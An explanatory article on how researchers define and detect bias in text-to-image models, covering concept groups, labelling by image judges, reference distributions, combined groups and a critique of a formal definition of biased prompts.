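# Defining and detecting bias toward concept groups in text-to-image generation

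## Background: prompts, random images and concept groups

A text-to-image model takes a written description, called the prompt, and generates an image to match. Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen are well-known examples. Most prompts leave out many details. "A photo of a nurse", for example, leaves out the nurse's gender, age and skin colour, so the model has to fill them in. If it fills in one of these details the same way nearly every time, people call the result biased. To check for this, an auditor generates many images, sorts them by that detail and compares the counts with some standard.

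### One prompt, many images

Entering the same prompt twice usually gives two different pictures. Many current models use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture. A number called the seed determines the noise, so anyone who reruns a model with the same seed, prompt and settings should get the same picture. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used this to compare four generations of Stable Diffusion, running the same 20 seeds for every model and occupation.

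A prompt therefore corresponds to a range of possible images, some more likely than others. Bias is a property of the whole range, so one image cannot show it. Suppose a model generates a single picture of a nurse, and the nurse is a woman. This would happen half the time with a model that draws men and women equally often, and every time with a model that draws only women. The picture is only twice as likely under the all-women model, which is very weak evidence.

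There is nothing wrong with a single picture of a female nurse, since plenty of nurses are women. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with cars. It compares slow image models with the accelerated versions that replace them to save computing time. Both kinds produce plausible cars, but they favour different colours when the prompt doesn't specify one, and the difference appears only when colours are counted over repeated samples. Naming a colour in the prompt shrank the gap by 74% to 90% across five accelerated models, as one would expect if the difference lies in the details that the prompt leaves open.

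### Concept groups and how to sort images into them

A concept group is a set of alternatives that an image can show, such as gender, age band or colour. Each alternative is a concept group value, so "female" is a value in the group gender. Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, connect images to values with a concept grouping function. To a computer, an image is a grid of pixels, each with three colour intensities between 0 and 255. The function takes the whole grid and returns one whole number:

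$$\mathrm{cgf}: \mathcal{I} \to \{0, 1, \dots, CG\}$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of all possible images and $CG$ is the number of values in the group. The numbers from 1 upward stand for the values, and 0 means "unrelated". Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of poor people that they generated with ChatGPT and DALL·E 3, using three functions:

| Concept group | 0 (unrelated) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
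|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | not a person | not poor | poor | – |
| Gender | not a person, or gender unrecognisable | female | male | – |
| Age | not a person | child | adult | elderly |

Their first picture shows an old man in poverty, so the functions return 2 for poverty, 2 for gender and 3 for age. The sixth shows someone only from behind, so it gets 0 for gender but still 2 for poverty. It therefore counts as a picture of a poor person but is excluded from questions about men and women.

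The formal definition assumes the function is given, but in practice either a person with labelling instructions or a vision-language model has to apply it. A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and can answer questions about them. In this role, it is called an image judge.

The share of unrelated images varies a lot between studies. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, asked for photorealistic portraits of a single hospital worker and had to replace only 68 of 15,000 images. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, used looser prompts, including "a photo of one real person who is loyal", and their annotators could not determine a gender in 12.48% of the images.

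In an invented example, an auditor sends "a photo of a nurse" to a model 50 times, with gender as the concept group. The function returns "female" for 45 images, "male" for 3 and "unrelated" for 2, because those two nurses have their backs to the camera. The share of women is 45/48, or about 94%, among images that show a recognisable gender, and 45/50, or 90%, among all images. Both figures are correct, so the auditor has to state whether the total includes the unrelated images.

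### Three things called bias

The count of 45 women could have different causes. The prompt might have specified women, the model might tend to generate women even when the prompt doesn't specify them, or the labels might be wrong. Researchers use the word "bias" for all three.

Cheng and colleagues call a prompt biased, or non-neutral, toward a concept group if it roughly fixes in advance which value the image will show. A neutral prompt gives no hint about the group. In their examples, "Generate an image of a poor person" is neutral about both gender and age, whereas a request for an "economically disadvantaged young lady" specifies both. A prompt can also be biased toward one group and neutral about another. For example, "a photo of a female nurse" specifies gender but not age. If a model produces only women for that prompt, the images shouldn't count as evidence of gender bias in the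 model, because the user asked for a woman.

The prompt "A photo of a nurse" doesn't specify a gender, so if most of the images show one gender, that points to the model. Vandewiele and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using five wordings of a prompt for a portrait of a nurse that never mentioned gender. Each model generated 500 images of nurses. The researchers labelled all 3,000 by hand and found that every nurse was a woman.

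Whether a tally counts as biased, and in which direction, depends on the reference distribution, which is the set of shares that would count as unbiased. Equal shares are one common choice and real workforce shares are another, and the two can indicate bias in opposite directions. For example, Gupta and Brown report 60% women among 100 nurse images from Stable Diffusion XL. That is 10 points above an equal split, which is about the margin of sampling error, but 27 points below the 87% of US registered nurses who are women.

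It is not always clear how much of an image's content comes from the prompt and how much comes from the model. When Vandewiele and colleagues asked the model FLUX.1-dev for a "corporate" portrait of a surgeon, 67% of the images showed men. When they replaced "corporate" with "beautiful", only 5% did. Neither adjective names or guarantees a gender, but the wording still seems to hint at one.

Errors in the labels also change the count, even though the images stay the same. Suppose five of the 45 "women" in the invented example are men whom the judge misread. The true count is then 40 women and 8 men, so the share of women falls from 94% to 83%. Lyu and colleagues show that real errors can be at least this serious. They labelled 6,000 images from three models by hand and compared the results with those of seven automatic gender detectors. None fully captured the level of bias shown by the hand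 labels, and some overstated it by as much as 26.95%.

Both nurse studies used Stable Diffusion XL, but Vandewiele and colleagues found no men in 500 images, while Gupta and Brown found 40 in 100. Chance cannot explain a gap of that size. The studies used different prompts, resolutions (1024 × 1024 pixels against 512 × 512) and other settings. They also differed in how they classified the images. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program trained mostly on real photographs. One author checked 50 of its labels by eye and agreed with 48, but those images were drawn at random from 20 occupations, so only two or three are likely to have been nurses. The check therefore cannot rule out that DeepFace misreads nurses, though it may well not. Someone would have to label the same nurse images by hand to find out.

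### Where the ideas come from

Most researchers on the subject write neutral prompts, generate a batch of images for each, label the images and count how often each class appears. Gupta and Brown place their own work in a line of research that includes two projects from 2023: DALL-Eval, a benchmark by Cho, Zala and Bansal, and an audit of 150 occupations by Luccioni and colleagues. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025), which deals with models that take no prompt, gives the simplest definition of bias, as an attribute's share in the generated images minus its share in an ideal reference distribution. For the invented nurses, with equal shares as the ideal, the bias is 0.94 − 0.50 = 0.44. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) describes an audit that submits each prompt 100 times and compares the resulting shares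 with a reference distribution from census data.

*Runtime Monitoring and Enforcement of Conditional Fairness in Generative AIs* (2025), by Chih-Hong Cheng, Changshun Wu, Xingyu Zhao, Saddek Bensalem and Harald Ruess, draws on formal verification, which studies whether a system obeys a precisely written specification. It treats the images a service generates as a sequence and checks them against rules in the style of linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this happens eventually" or "this keeps happening". One rule might require that a woman appear at least once within a fixed number of pictures of poor people. A sequence can have acceptable averages and still break this rule if it contains one long run of men. The fairness is "conditional" because each rule must specify the subject of the pictures. In the paper's tests, the same service mixed men and women well for successful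 business leaders but poorly for poor people. The work first appeared as a preprint in April 2024, was revised and retitled in August 2025, and was presented at the conference Runtime Verification 2025 (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites it as one of the clearest cases of a fairness standard with an explicit pass-or-fail rule. Many of the audits covered in the survey measure the distance to an ideal without fixing how much distance is acceptable.

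### What the harm is supposed to be

Smith and colleagues use "bias" for a description and "fairness" for a standard. A skewed tally is bias. It becomes a question of fairness once somebody states what the tally ought to be, and they complain that researchers seldom defend the ideal they pick. The survey sorts the biases in the literature into six types, and three of them matter most for counting images:

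- **Representation bias:** the images favour some groups over others, as when a neutral job title yields mostly men.
- **Stereotyping bias:** the model links a group with a role, trait or setting that the prompt did not mention. The survey's example comes from Bianchi and colleagues (2023), who entered "a person stealing" and got people with dark skin.
- **Amplification bias:** the model's shares move away from those in its training data. Seshadri and colleagues (2024) found about 10% women in images of engineers, against 25% in the training set.

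The types overlap. The invented nurses show both representation bias and stereotyping, since the tally ties a gender to a job. Nobody can tell whether they show amplification without a count of the nurses in the training data. The meaning of "amplification" also varies. Gupta and Brown measure it against the workforce, so for them the 31% of women among Stable Diffusion XL's hair stylists is 61 points below the 92% in US employment figures. A simple tally of who appears would miss the survey's other types: mixed-up roles in scenes with several people, safety filters that block some identities more than others, and drawing errors that are more frequent for some groups.

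The main argument for harm is that pictures shape what people take to be typical. Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which images altered beliefs about how groups are distributed in the real world. This evidence is decent but indirect, because the studies concern image search results and other online images, and generated images might affect people differently. Vandewiele and colleagues worry about recruitment and teaching material that shows no male nurses, which is a plausible concern, but they did not test it.

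A different kind of harm arises when generated images are used to train another system. Yin and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures from accelerated models, once with unselected pictures and once with a selection whose mix of details was closer to the slower model's. Training on the selected pictures raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points overall and by 7.5 points for the group on which the classifier did worst.

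## Choosing the concept group and its values

An auditor begins by choosing a concept group, listing its values, deciding which images count as unrelated or unreadable, and defining what an image must show to be counted. Each of these choices can change the result, even for the same images.

### Values, unreadable images and conditions

Take the 50 invented nurses again, with age as the concept group. Two have their backs to the camera. Suppose that 36 of the other 48 look younger than 40, 10 look 40 to 59, and 2 look 60 or older. The result then depends on how the auditor divides up the ages:

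| Values on the list | Largest share | Equal share | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 40; 40–59; 60 and over | 36/48 = 75% | 33% | 42 points |
| under 40; 40 and over | 36/48 = 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| under 60; 60 and over | 46/48 = 96% | 50% | 46 points |
| under 40; 40–59 (oldest left out) | 36/46 = 78% | 50% | 28 points |

The second and fourth lists make the skew look much milder, and both hide the fact that old nurses are almost missing.

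The same problem occurs in real audits. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, generated 56,000 portraits with eight models, using a neutral prompt and six prompts that named an emotion. They first sorted the neutral portraits into five age bands and found that more than 60% of the faces from one model, SANA, were White females aged 10 to 19. For their analysis of combined groups, they merged everyone under 40 into "young". This made SANA's portraits 100% young, which would not distinguish a model that draws teenagers from one that draws 35-year-olds.

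They had a stronger reason to merge ethnic categories. Their classifier was much less accurate on Latino and Indian faces than on White, Black and Asian ones, so they put Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into a single value, "Others". Merging them makes the labels more reliable. But if a model stopped drawing Latino people and drew Indian people instead, the count for "Others" would stay the same.

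Auditors also differ in how they treat unreadable images. In *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025), the image judge chooses from a closed list such as "male, female", so every image gets a value. In the invented nurse example, the judge would have to guess for the two nurses who face away, so the share of women could be anywhere from 45/50 to 47/50. The benchmark *BiasIG* (2026) lets its judge answer "unknown", retries with a cleared history, and discards the image if the judge keeps failing. Wei and colleagues discarded images without a detectable face and generated replacements.

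Discarding unreadable images can skew the results if those images differ from the rest, as they may. In Wei and colleagues' audit, prompts for fearful people had the highest rejection rate because several models often drew people with both hands over their faces. If a model draws that pose more often for women, the remaining images will overstate the share of men. An auditor should report how many images were discarded for each prompt.

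Cheng and colleagues write the condition on the subject of the images as a filter that they apply twice. To test gender among poor people, they keep the sequence

$$\mathrm{rm}\big(\mathrm{rm}(\langle img_i\rangle,\ \mathrm{cgf}_{poor},\ \{0,1\}),\ \mathrm{cgf}_{gender},\ \{0\}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{rm}$ removes every image whose value is in the braces. The inner step removes images that show no person or a person who isn't poor. The outer step removes images with no recognisable gender. Suppose, in another invented example, that a service generates 500 images, that 60 of them show poor people, and that 5 of those 60 show the person only from behind. The test then uses 55 images.

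Without a condition, different subjects mix, which can even reverse a result. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) generated 66,240 images of people in 92 occupations with four models. The prompts gave no setting, a setting that suits the job, or an unrelated one. The paper scored how concentrated each attribute was, from 0 for evenly spread values to 1 for a single value. When it pooled all the occupations, unrelated settings raised the average score from 0.452 to 0.499. When it scored each occupation separately and then averaged, the score fell from 0.724 to 0.694. Unrelated settings made the occupations look more alike without making the average occupation more uniform.

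### Fixed lists and proposed groups

*BiasIG* checks sex, race and age for every prompt. A fixed list makes results comparable between models and over time, and people can test the image judge thoroughly because it only has to recognise a few values. But the checks will miss any skew in a group that isn't on the list. Several earlier frameworks have the same limit. *BiasConnect* (2025) describes them as using predefined categories such as gender, skin tone, culture and location.

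Two projects from 2023 and 2024 had a language model propose the groups instead. Both call a concept group a "bias" or "bias axis" even before anyone has measured any bias. The versions of Stable Diffusion they tested are now several generations old, so their findings about those models are only of historical interest, but later researchers still build on their methods.

The pipeline of D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *OpenBias*, starts from a large set of captions and works as follows:

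1. The researchers collect captions that people wrote for real photographs. One of their two sources, COCO, supplied about 123,000 captions that mention a single person.
2. A language model, Llama 2, reads each caption and proposes concept groups, each with a list of values and a question. For "A picture of a doctor", the groups include gender, with the values "male" and "female" and the question "What is the gender of the doctor?"
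3. The pipeline merges groups that share 75% of their values and drops groups that come from fewer than 30 captions.
4. It removes captions that already answer the question. "An image of a large dog", for example, can't be used to test the size of dogs. Llama 2 checks for this, and a second filter searches the caption for the values and their synonyms.
5. The text-to-image model generates ten images for each of 100 captions, so each group gets 1,000 images.
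6. A vision-language model, LLaVA, answers the question for each image by choosing one of the values or "unknown". The pipeline leaves the unknowns out of the statistics.
7. The pipeline computes the share of each value, both for single captions and averaged over all captions, and ranks the groups with a severity score.

D'Incà and colleagues found some familiar skews this way, such as Stable Diffusion XL drawing only men for a caption about a traffic officer. They also found skews that a fixed list would have missed. The model tended to draw yellow trains and laptops with an Apple logo, and it drew Black children for "Small child hurrying toward a bus on a dirt road".

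Results for single captions sometimes differed from the averages. The type of motorcycle was far more skewed within captions than across them, which suggests that the model drew different types in different settings. The type of bed was skewed both within and across captions.

To check the pipeline, D'Incà and colleagues showed 55 people sets of ten images and asked which value was most common in each set. The participants' answers matched the pipeline's in 67% of cases. This is only moderate agreement, and it doesn't show whether the image judge or the participants made the errors. The supplement to *OpenBias* also compares the gender skew of 36 occupations with figures from an earlier paper, on a scale from 0 for an equal split to 1 for a single gender. The scores were close for nurses (0.94 and 0.99) but far apart for cooks (0.00 and 0.82), and the average difference was 0.20.

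Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, start from a single prompt. A language model, GPT-3.5, lists concept groups that might matter for that prompt and then writes altered prompts for each group. For "a photo of a nurse" and gender, these could be "a photo of a female nurse" and "a photo of a male nurse". The text-to-image model generates 48 images for the original prompt and 48 for each altered one. A vision-language model answers the same questions about every image, and the software counts the words in its answers. It then calculates how far the word counts of two sets overlap:

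$$\mathrm{CAS} = \frac{\sum_w \min(a_w, b_w)}{\sum_w \max(a_w, b_w)}$$

CAS stands for Concept Association Score. The word $w$ occurs $a_w$ times for the original prompt and $b_w$ times for the altered prompt. A score of 1 means the counts are identical.

As an invented example, suppose the answers for the original nurses contain "woman" 45 times and "man" 3 times, those for the female nurses contain "woman" 48 times, and those for the male nurses contain "man" 48 times. The original set scores 45/51 = 0.88 against the female nurses and 3/93 = 0.03 against the male nurses. A second score measures how unequal these similarities are by taking the mean absolute deviation of the CAS values and rescaling it to run from 0 to 1. For these nurses it is 0.85.

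This method works with open-ended answers, so the judge doesn't need a list of values. But the method requires many images. At 48 images per prompt, a prompt and its ten altered versions take 11 × 48 = 528 images.

Across 11 occupations, images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average CAS of 0.56 with the male versions and 0.44 with the female ones. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the averages were 0.52 and 0.48. When people rated the strength of societal biases in the images, their ranking correlated with the deviation score's ranking at 0.51.

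Chinchure and colleagues also tested the groups that the language model proposed. For each of 100 prompts, crowd workers saw ten groups, some from the model and the rest picked at random, and marked the ones that could be relevant. They agreed with 90% of the model's proposals, but the model had proposed only 54% of the groups they marked, or 87% when counting only common societal biases. The workers could only mark groups on their list, so the model's true coverage is probably lower.

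*MineTheGap* (2025), which describes a system that searches for prompts with strong biases, gives examples of how OpenBias can go wrong. For "A lioness walking in tall grass", OpenBias proposed the animal, the height of the grass and the colour of the animal as groups, and the image judge had trouble answering the questions. For 200 prompts that MineTheGap had found, OpenBias proposed only 19 different groups. These examples come from a paper on a rival method, so they are better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they happen.

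### Looking at the images first

A language model that reads only the prompt has no information about the images. In *AutoDebias* (2025), a vision-language model looks at a few images and lists attributes that appear unusually often although the prompt doesn't mention them, such as bandanas on doctors. An attribute must then pass a threshold, because it can appear often in a small sample by chance. If the two values of a group are equally likely, ten images will still split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, so checking 100 such groups would produce around 11 false alarms on average.

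*Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Eschner, Labadie-Tamayo et al., 2025) introduces ViBEx, a tool that lets people look for bias by inspecting generated images. The user chooses two values, such as "woman" and "man", looks at 50 images of each, and types in any feature they want to test. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, then estimates which value the feature leans toward. The user can also test the reverse by generating images of the feature, such as "a person with gray hair", and checking whether they look more like the women or the men.

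Four experts in AI, media ethics and digital humanism tried ViBEx on Stable Diffusion 3, and the three who studied gender tested 20 features. They found that "beautiful", "dark skin" and "bright colors" leaned toward women, which Eschner and colleagues had not seen reported before. The researchers then generated 50 new images for each feature and classified the faces with FairFace, a program that estimates gender, race and age. Those three features still leaned toward women, but most of the others that had seemed to lean toward women now leaned toward men.

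Eschner and colleagues think this is probably because Stable Diffusion 3 draws more men in general. Suppose, for example, that 80% of a model's pictures show a man and the rest show a woman, and that bare arms appear in 10% of the pictures of men and 30% of the pictures of women. Then 8% of all its pictures show a man with bare arms and 6% show a woman with bare arms. Bare arms are three times as common among the women, yet most of the people with bare arms are men. An auditor has to say which of these two comparisons the test makes.

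The researchers also gave the starting prompts to the first stage of TIBET. Its proposals covered only half of the features that the experts had found, missing specific ones such as "happy" and "bright colors". Four experts are a small sample, and a current language model might do better than GPT-3.5. Still, the result supports combining a fixed list with some open exploration. Kolli and colleagues do this with fixed values for 27 attributes and free descriptions for the other three (objects, clothes and activities).

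### Which associations count as bias

An open search finds associations such as yellow trains as well as male traffic officers, and researchers disagree about whether both are biases. D'Incà and colleagues count any departure from equal shares as a bias. Chinchure and colleagues distinguish societal biases, such as drawing programmers as men, from incidental correlations, such as giving them glasses, but call both "bias". Eschner and colleagues use the word only for associations that can do social harm. They see nothing wrong with pictures of men often including beards, and they let the user decide which associations are biases and which are expected.

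Statistics can't settle whether an association is a stereotype. In Kolli and colleagues' images, all four models drew nurses as women 99% of the time, and the share barely changed when the nurse was in an unrelated setting. The link between welders and gloves was weaker but just as stable. However, gloves protect a welder's hands, whereas nothing about nursing requires a woman. Kolli and colleagues accept that their scores can't distinguish these cases, and say that calling an association a stereotype takes a normative judgement.

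Some associations are hard to remove without damaging the meaning of the prompt. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts that give a worker clothes or objects, and found that these details changed the gender skew. On a scale where 0 means balanced, adding a scarf raised the score for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, while adding a briefcase lowered the score for secretaries.

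They then tried to remove the association with women from "an assistant wearing a pink hat". The model represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. If $c$ is the vector of a word in the prompt and $s$ is the vector for "woman", they replaced $c$ with

$$c^* = c - \frac{\langle c, s\rangle}{\langle s, s\rangle}\, s$$

which subtracts the part of $c$ that points in the direction of $s$. When they did this for "an assistant" alone, or for "a pink hat" alone, the model drew a man. When they did it for both phrases at once, it drew a hat and no person. Their explanation is that "woman" also carries the meaning "human", so the subtraction removed that as well. This is a single illustrated prompt, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Li and colleagues conclude that a correlation can be a meaningful association or an unintended bias, depending on how sensitive the attribute is.

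Part of this disagreement is only about what to call "bias", since everyone can accept the same counts. Leaving the decision to each user is reasonable for exploration but risky in an audit, because someone who has already seen the counts can choose the verdict that suits them. A safer approach is to write down beforehand which groups matter and why, and to report any other imbalance only as a skew. In the nurse example, the list would include gender but not hospital uniforms.

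### What labels based on appearance can establish

A generated person has no gender identity, ancestry or date of birth, so a label such as "female" only records how the person looks. This is why Wei and colleagues write of "male-coded" and "female-coded" faces. If an auditor labels 94% of generated nurses "female", they can conclude that most viewers would probably see a woman in about 94% of the pictures. That is enough to support a claim about stereotypes, because pictures convey stereotypes through what viewers see, but it doesn't support claims about gender identity. A list with only two values also leaves no way to label a face as androgynous.

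Labels for ethnicity are less certain. Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to sort faces. They identified White, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. A better classifier might not help much if the face doesn't contain the information needed to tell these groups apart. The supplement to *OpenBias* compares its labels with those from a classifier based on photographs of people who had stated their own gender and ethnicity. The two agreed on 98% of generated images for gender and 78% for race. This shows that the labels roughly match how people in those categories look, but generated people have no identity of their own to check the labels against.

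### Combined groups

A model can produce every value of two groups and still leave out some combinations. Suppose the 48 readable nurses divide up like this (again, the counts are invented):

| | Under 40 | 40–59 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| Men | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both genders and all three age bands appear, but there are no old women and no young men. Auditing gender and age separately would miss these gaps.

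Wei and colleagues looked for such gaps across 24 combinations of two genders, four ethnic categories and three age bands. With the neutral prompt, only about seven combinations per model each made up at least 1% of the images. Black women under 40 made up 1.3% of the images on average, compared with an estimated 5.3% of the world's population. Four of the eight models generated none in 1,000 images, but those models generated almost no Black people, so an audit of ethnicity alone would have revealed the problem.

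The other four models are a better test of whether combined groups add information. If gender, age and ethnicity were independent, multiplying their shares would predict the number of young Black women. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 this predicts 23 in 1,000 images, but there were only 6. FLUX had 19 instead of 25 and Qwen-Image 17 instead of 21, gaps small enough that chance could easily explain them. The last model, Wan2.1, also had fewer than its own shares predict, 64 instead of 93, though Wei and colleagues treat it as an exception because 64 exceeds the world share.

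Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. With $K$ groups of two values each, there are $2^K$ combinations, so ten groups need at least 1,024 images. Cheng and colleagues propose a weaker test, adapted from software testing. For every two groups, each pair of values must appear together in at least one image. Ten groups form 45 pairs with four value pairs each, or 180 value pairs in total. Each image contains 45 of these, and six well-chosen images can cover them all.

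A case with three groups shows how this works. Suppose an auditor looks at the gender and age of a nurse and at whether the scene is indoors:

| Image | Gender | Age | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman | under 40 | indoors |
| 2 | woman | 40 and over | outdoors |
| 3 | man | under 40 | outdoors |
| 4 | man | 40 and over | indoors |

These four images contain all 12 value pairs. Women and men each appear in both age bands and both settings, and each age band appears in both settings. But four of the eight full combinations are missing, including a woman under 40 outdoors, so a model can pass the pair test and still never draw some combinations. Failing the test is more informative, because a model that misses a pair also misses every full combination that contains it.

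To measure partial success, Cheng and colleagues divide the number of value pairs that appear by the number required:

$$\text{pair coverage} = \frac{\text{value pairs that appear}}{\sum_{x<y} CG_x \cdot CG_y}$$

As before, $CG_x$ is the number of values in group $x$. The 48 nurses show four of the six combinations of gender and age, so their coverage is 4/6, or 0.67.

They tried this on GLM-4, a system from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, by generating several sequences of 80 images of a "successful person". Their four groups were demographics, gender, occupation and whether the person had a fuller figure. They prompted the system to vary these and to make each image different from the earlier ones. Even so, coverage stayed below 0.4 in every sequence, and in all but one it hardly rose after the first 25 images, as the system kept generating the same kinds of people, such as doctors. The figure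 of 0.4 is hard to interpret on its own, because a long list of occupations creates many pairs that 80 images might not cover. The lack of growth after 25 images is stronger evidence, because another 55 images should have produced more of the missing pairs if those pairs were merely uncommon.

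## Deciding whether a prompt is biased toward a concept group

After choosing the concept group, the auditor should test only prompts that leave open which concept in the group the image should show. "A photo of a female nurse" is easy to classify, but "a photo of a pope" and "a photo of a nurse with a beard" are harder, and it is difficult to write an exact definition that handles all three.

### The published definition

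Cheng and colleagues have published two versions of the definition. In the revised version, a prompt $p$ is biased with respect to concept group $i$ if and only if

$$\exists\, cg \in \{1, \dots, CG_i\}:\ \mathrm{cgf}_i(\mathcal{G}(p)) = cg$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the generator (the text-to-image model), and $\mathcal{G}(p)$ is the image it returns for the prompt $p$. As before, $\mathrm{cgf}_i$ is the concept grouping function. The symbol $\exists$ means "there is", and $cg$ is one of the group's values, so it is never 0 ("unrelated"). The line therefore means that the prompt's image shows one of the group's values.

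This condition is much too easy to meet. Cheng and colleagues define $\mathcal{G}$ as a function from prompts to images, so it returns one fixed image for each prompt. If $\mathcal{G}$ returns a picture of a woman for "a photo of a nurse", the formula holds with $cg$ = female and the prompt counts as biased. A picture of a man would also make the prompt biased, with $cg$ = male. The formula fails only if the picture shows nobody with a recognisable gender. Even "Generate an image of a poor person", which the paper gives as an example of a neutral prompt, counts as biased if the person's face is visible.

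The sentence that explains the formula makes the intention clearer. It describes a biased prompt as one that guarantees an image which "always" shows the value. "Always" only makes sense if the same prompt can yield different images. Let $s$ stand for whatever varies between runs, such as the seed. The intended condition is then

$$\exists\, cg \in \{1, \dots, CG_i\}\ \ \forall s:\ \mathrm{cgf}_i(\mathcal{G}(p, s)) = cg$$

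where $\forall$ means "for every". There must be one value that every possible image shows. The order of the two symbols matters. With $\forall s$ first, the condition would be that every image shows some value or other, which is true of a model that draws half its nurses as women and half as men.

The first version, from April 2024, required the value to appear whatever conversation precedes the prompt. This suits a service like ChatGPT, where earlier messages can influence a picture. If $h$ is the earlier conversation and $h \cdot p$ is that conversation followed by the prompt, the condition amounts to

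$$\exists\, cg \in \{1, \dots, CG_i\}\ \ \forall h:\ \mathrm{cgf}_i(\mathcal{G}(h \cdot p)) = cg$$

This version does contain an "every", and it can give a sensible answer for nurses. If the user has already asked for pictures of men only and the service complies, "a photo of a nurse" yields a man, so the prompt doesn't fix the gender. But the user might also have written "whenever I ask for a woman, draw a man". If the service complies, "a photo of a female nurse" doesn't guarantee a woman, and hardly any prompt would count as biased. The first version also doesn't help with a model that accepts only a single prompt, because $h$ is then always empty and the condition is the same as the revised formula.

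Some pictures of "a female nurse" will show her from behind. The function returns 0 for these, the value for unrelated images, so strictly speaking the prompt doesn't always yield "female". The simplest solution is to ignore unrelated images and apply the condition to the rest, if there are any. A footnote in the paper also allows a probabilistic guarantee instead of "always".

### How the most biased model passes

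Cheng and colleagues need this definition for a test of the model itself, which they call inherent fairness. A service's images may be varied only because its users asked for variety, so the test considers what happens when all the prompts are neutral. Take the images that remain after the filters for subject and readability, and let $p'_1, p'_2, \dots$ be the prompts behind them. For every such sequence, an inherently fair generator must satisfy

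$$\big(\forall i:\ p'_i \text{ is not biased}\big)\ \rightarrow\ \big(\forall k \in \{1, \dots, CG\}\ \ \exists m:\ \mathrm{cgf}(img'_m) = k\big)$$

The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right side". If no prompt is biased, every value must eventually appear. An if-then statement is true when its "if" part is false, so any sequence containing a biased prompt automatically satisfies the condition.

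Suppose a hypothetical model A draws a woman every time it receives "a photo of a nurse", and a hypothetical model B does so 94% of the time. Because every possible image from model A shows the same value, the prompt counts as biased, the images are exempt from the test, and model A passes. For model B, the prompt counts as neutral, so the images are tested. The exemption was meant for prompts that ask for a woman, but it also covers a model that draws only women when the prompt doesn't specify a gender.

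This could easily happen. In Vandewiele and colleagues' audit, all six models drew only women as nurses. No sample can prove that a model would never draw a man as a nurse, but an auditor who relied on this sample would exclude the nurse prompts for all six models.

Model B passes as well. If a user sends one prompt repeatedly and the group has two values, no model can fail the test. If only one value is possible, the prompt counts as biased and is exempt. If both are possible and the images are independent, both will eventually appear with probability 1, even if the model draws only one man per million nurses. A stricter test that limits the gap between appearances could catch model B, but it would still exempt model A.

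An output-based definition also misclassifies explicit requests when models don't follow them. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,831 sets of three prompts, which describe the same scene with an attribute left open, with the stereotypical attribute, and with the opposite attribute. The model Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew a man in every sampled image when the prompt was "a woman mover helping with relocation". An output-based definition would therefore classify a prompt that asks for a woman as biased toward "male".

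In the scenes where all three images for the open prompt showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of the requests for the stereotypical attribute but only 54% of the requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31% of the images for the opposite attribute. Dai and colleagues had selected scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned toward the stereotype, so these rates don't apply to prompts in general. But Stable Diffusion 3, which wasn't used to select the scenes, showed the same pattern, following 96% of the requests for the stereotypical attribute and 38% of the requests for the opposite. Many prompts that explicitly name a value would count as neutral only because the model often gets them wrong.

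### Judging the prompt by its wording

The alternative is to classify a prompt by its wording instead of its images. A prompt fixes a value if an image with a different value would not match it. A picture of a male nurse matches "a photo of a nurse", so that prompt is neutral no matter what the model draws. "A woman mover" fixes the value "female", so the men that Qwen-Image drew for it are mistakes. Because the classification doesn't depend on the model, an auditor can label a list of prompts once and use it for every model.

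The simplest rules of this kind forbid certain words. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses a language model to write the test prompts and instructs it, "Do not mention the person's gender or use gendered pronouns." For pictures of several people, the instructions also forbid names. Such rules are easy to apply, but a prompt can follow them and still imply gender, for example by mentioning a beard.

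One disadvantage of judging by wording is that it requires human judgement. Deciding whether a picture would be a wrong answer to the prompt takes knowledge of the language and sometimes of history, and reasonable people may disagree. With the output-based definition, by contrast, anyone who can run the model can look for a counterexample.

Words can also influence a model without requiring anything, as "corporate" and "beautiful" did in Vandewiele and colleagues' prompts for a surgeon.

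Dai and colleagues looked for such hints in 300 scenes by having a language model, GPT-5.6, mark whether each supposedly neutral prompt contained a cue for the stereotype or its opposite. Only 37% of the scene prompts had no cue, compared with 98% of bare templates such as "a photo of" followed by the subject. When they generated images with Stable Diffusion 3, scenes with a cue produced images that leaned further in the cue's direction than images from the template did. But scenes in which GPT-5.6 found no cue also changed the lean by more than chance would explain, so image models apparently respond to details that a careful reader wouldn't call a hint. The mean squared difference from the template for these scenes was 0.167, compared with 0.097 when the researchers shuffled the labels.

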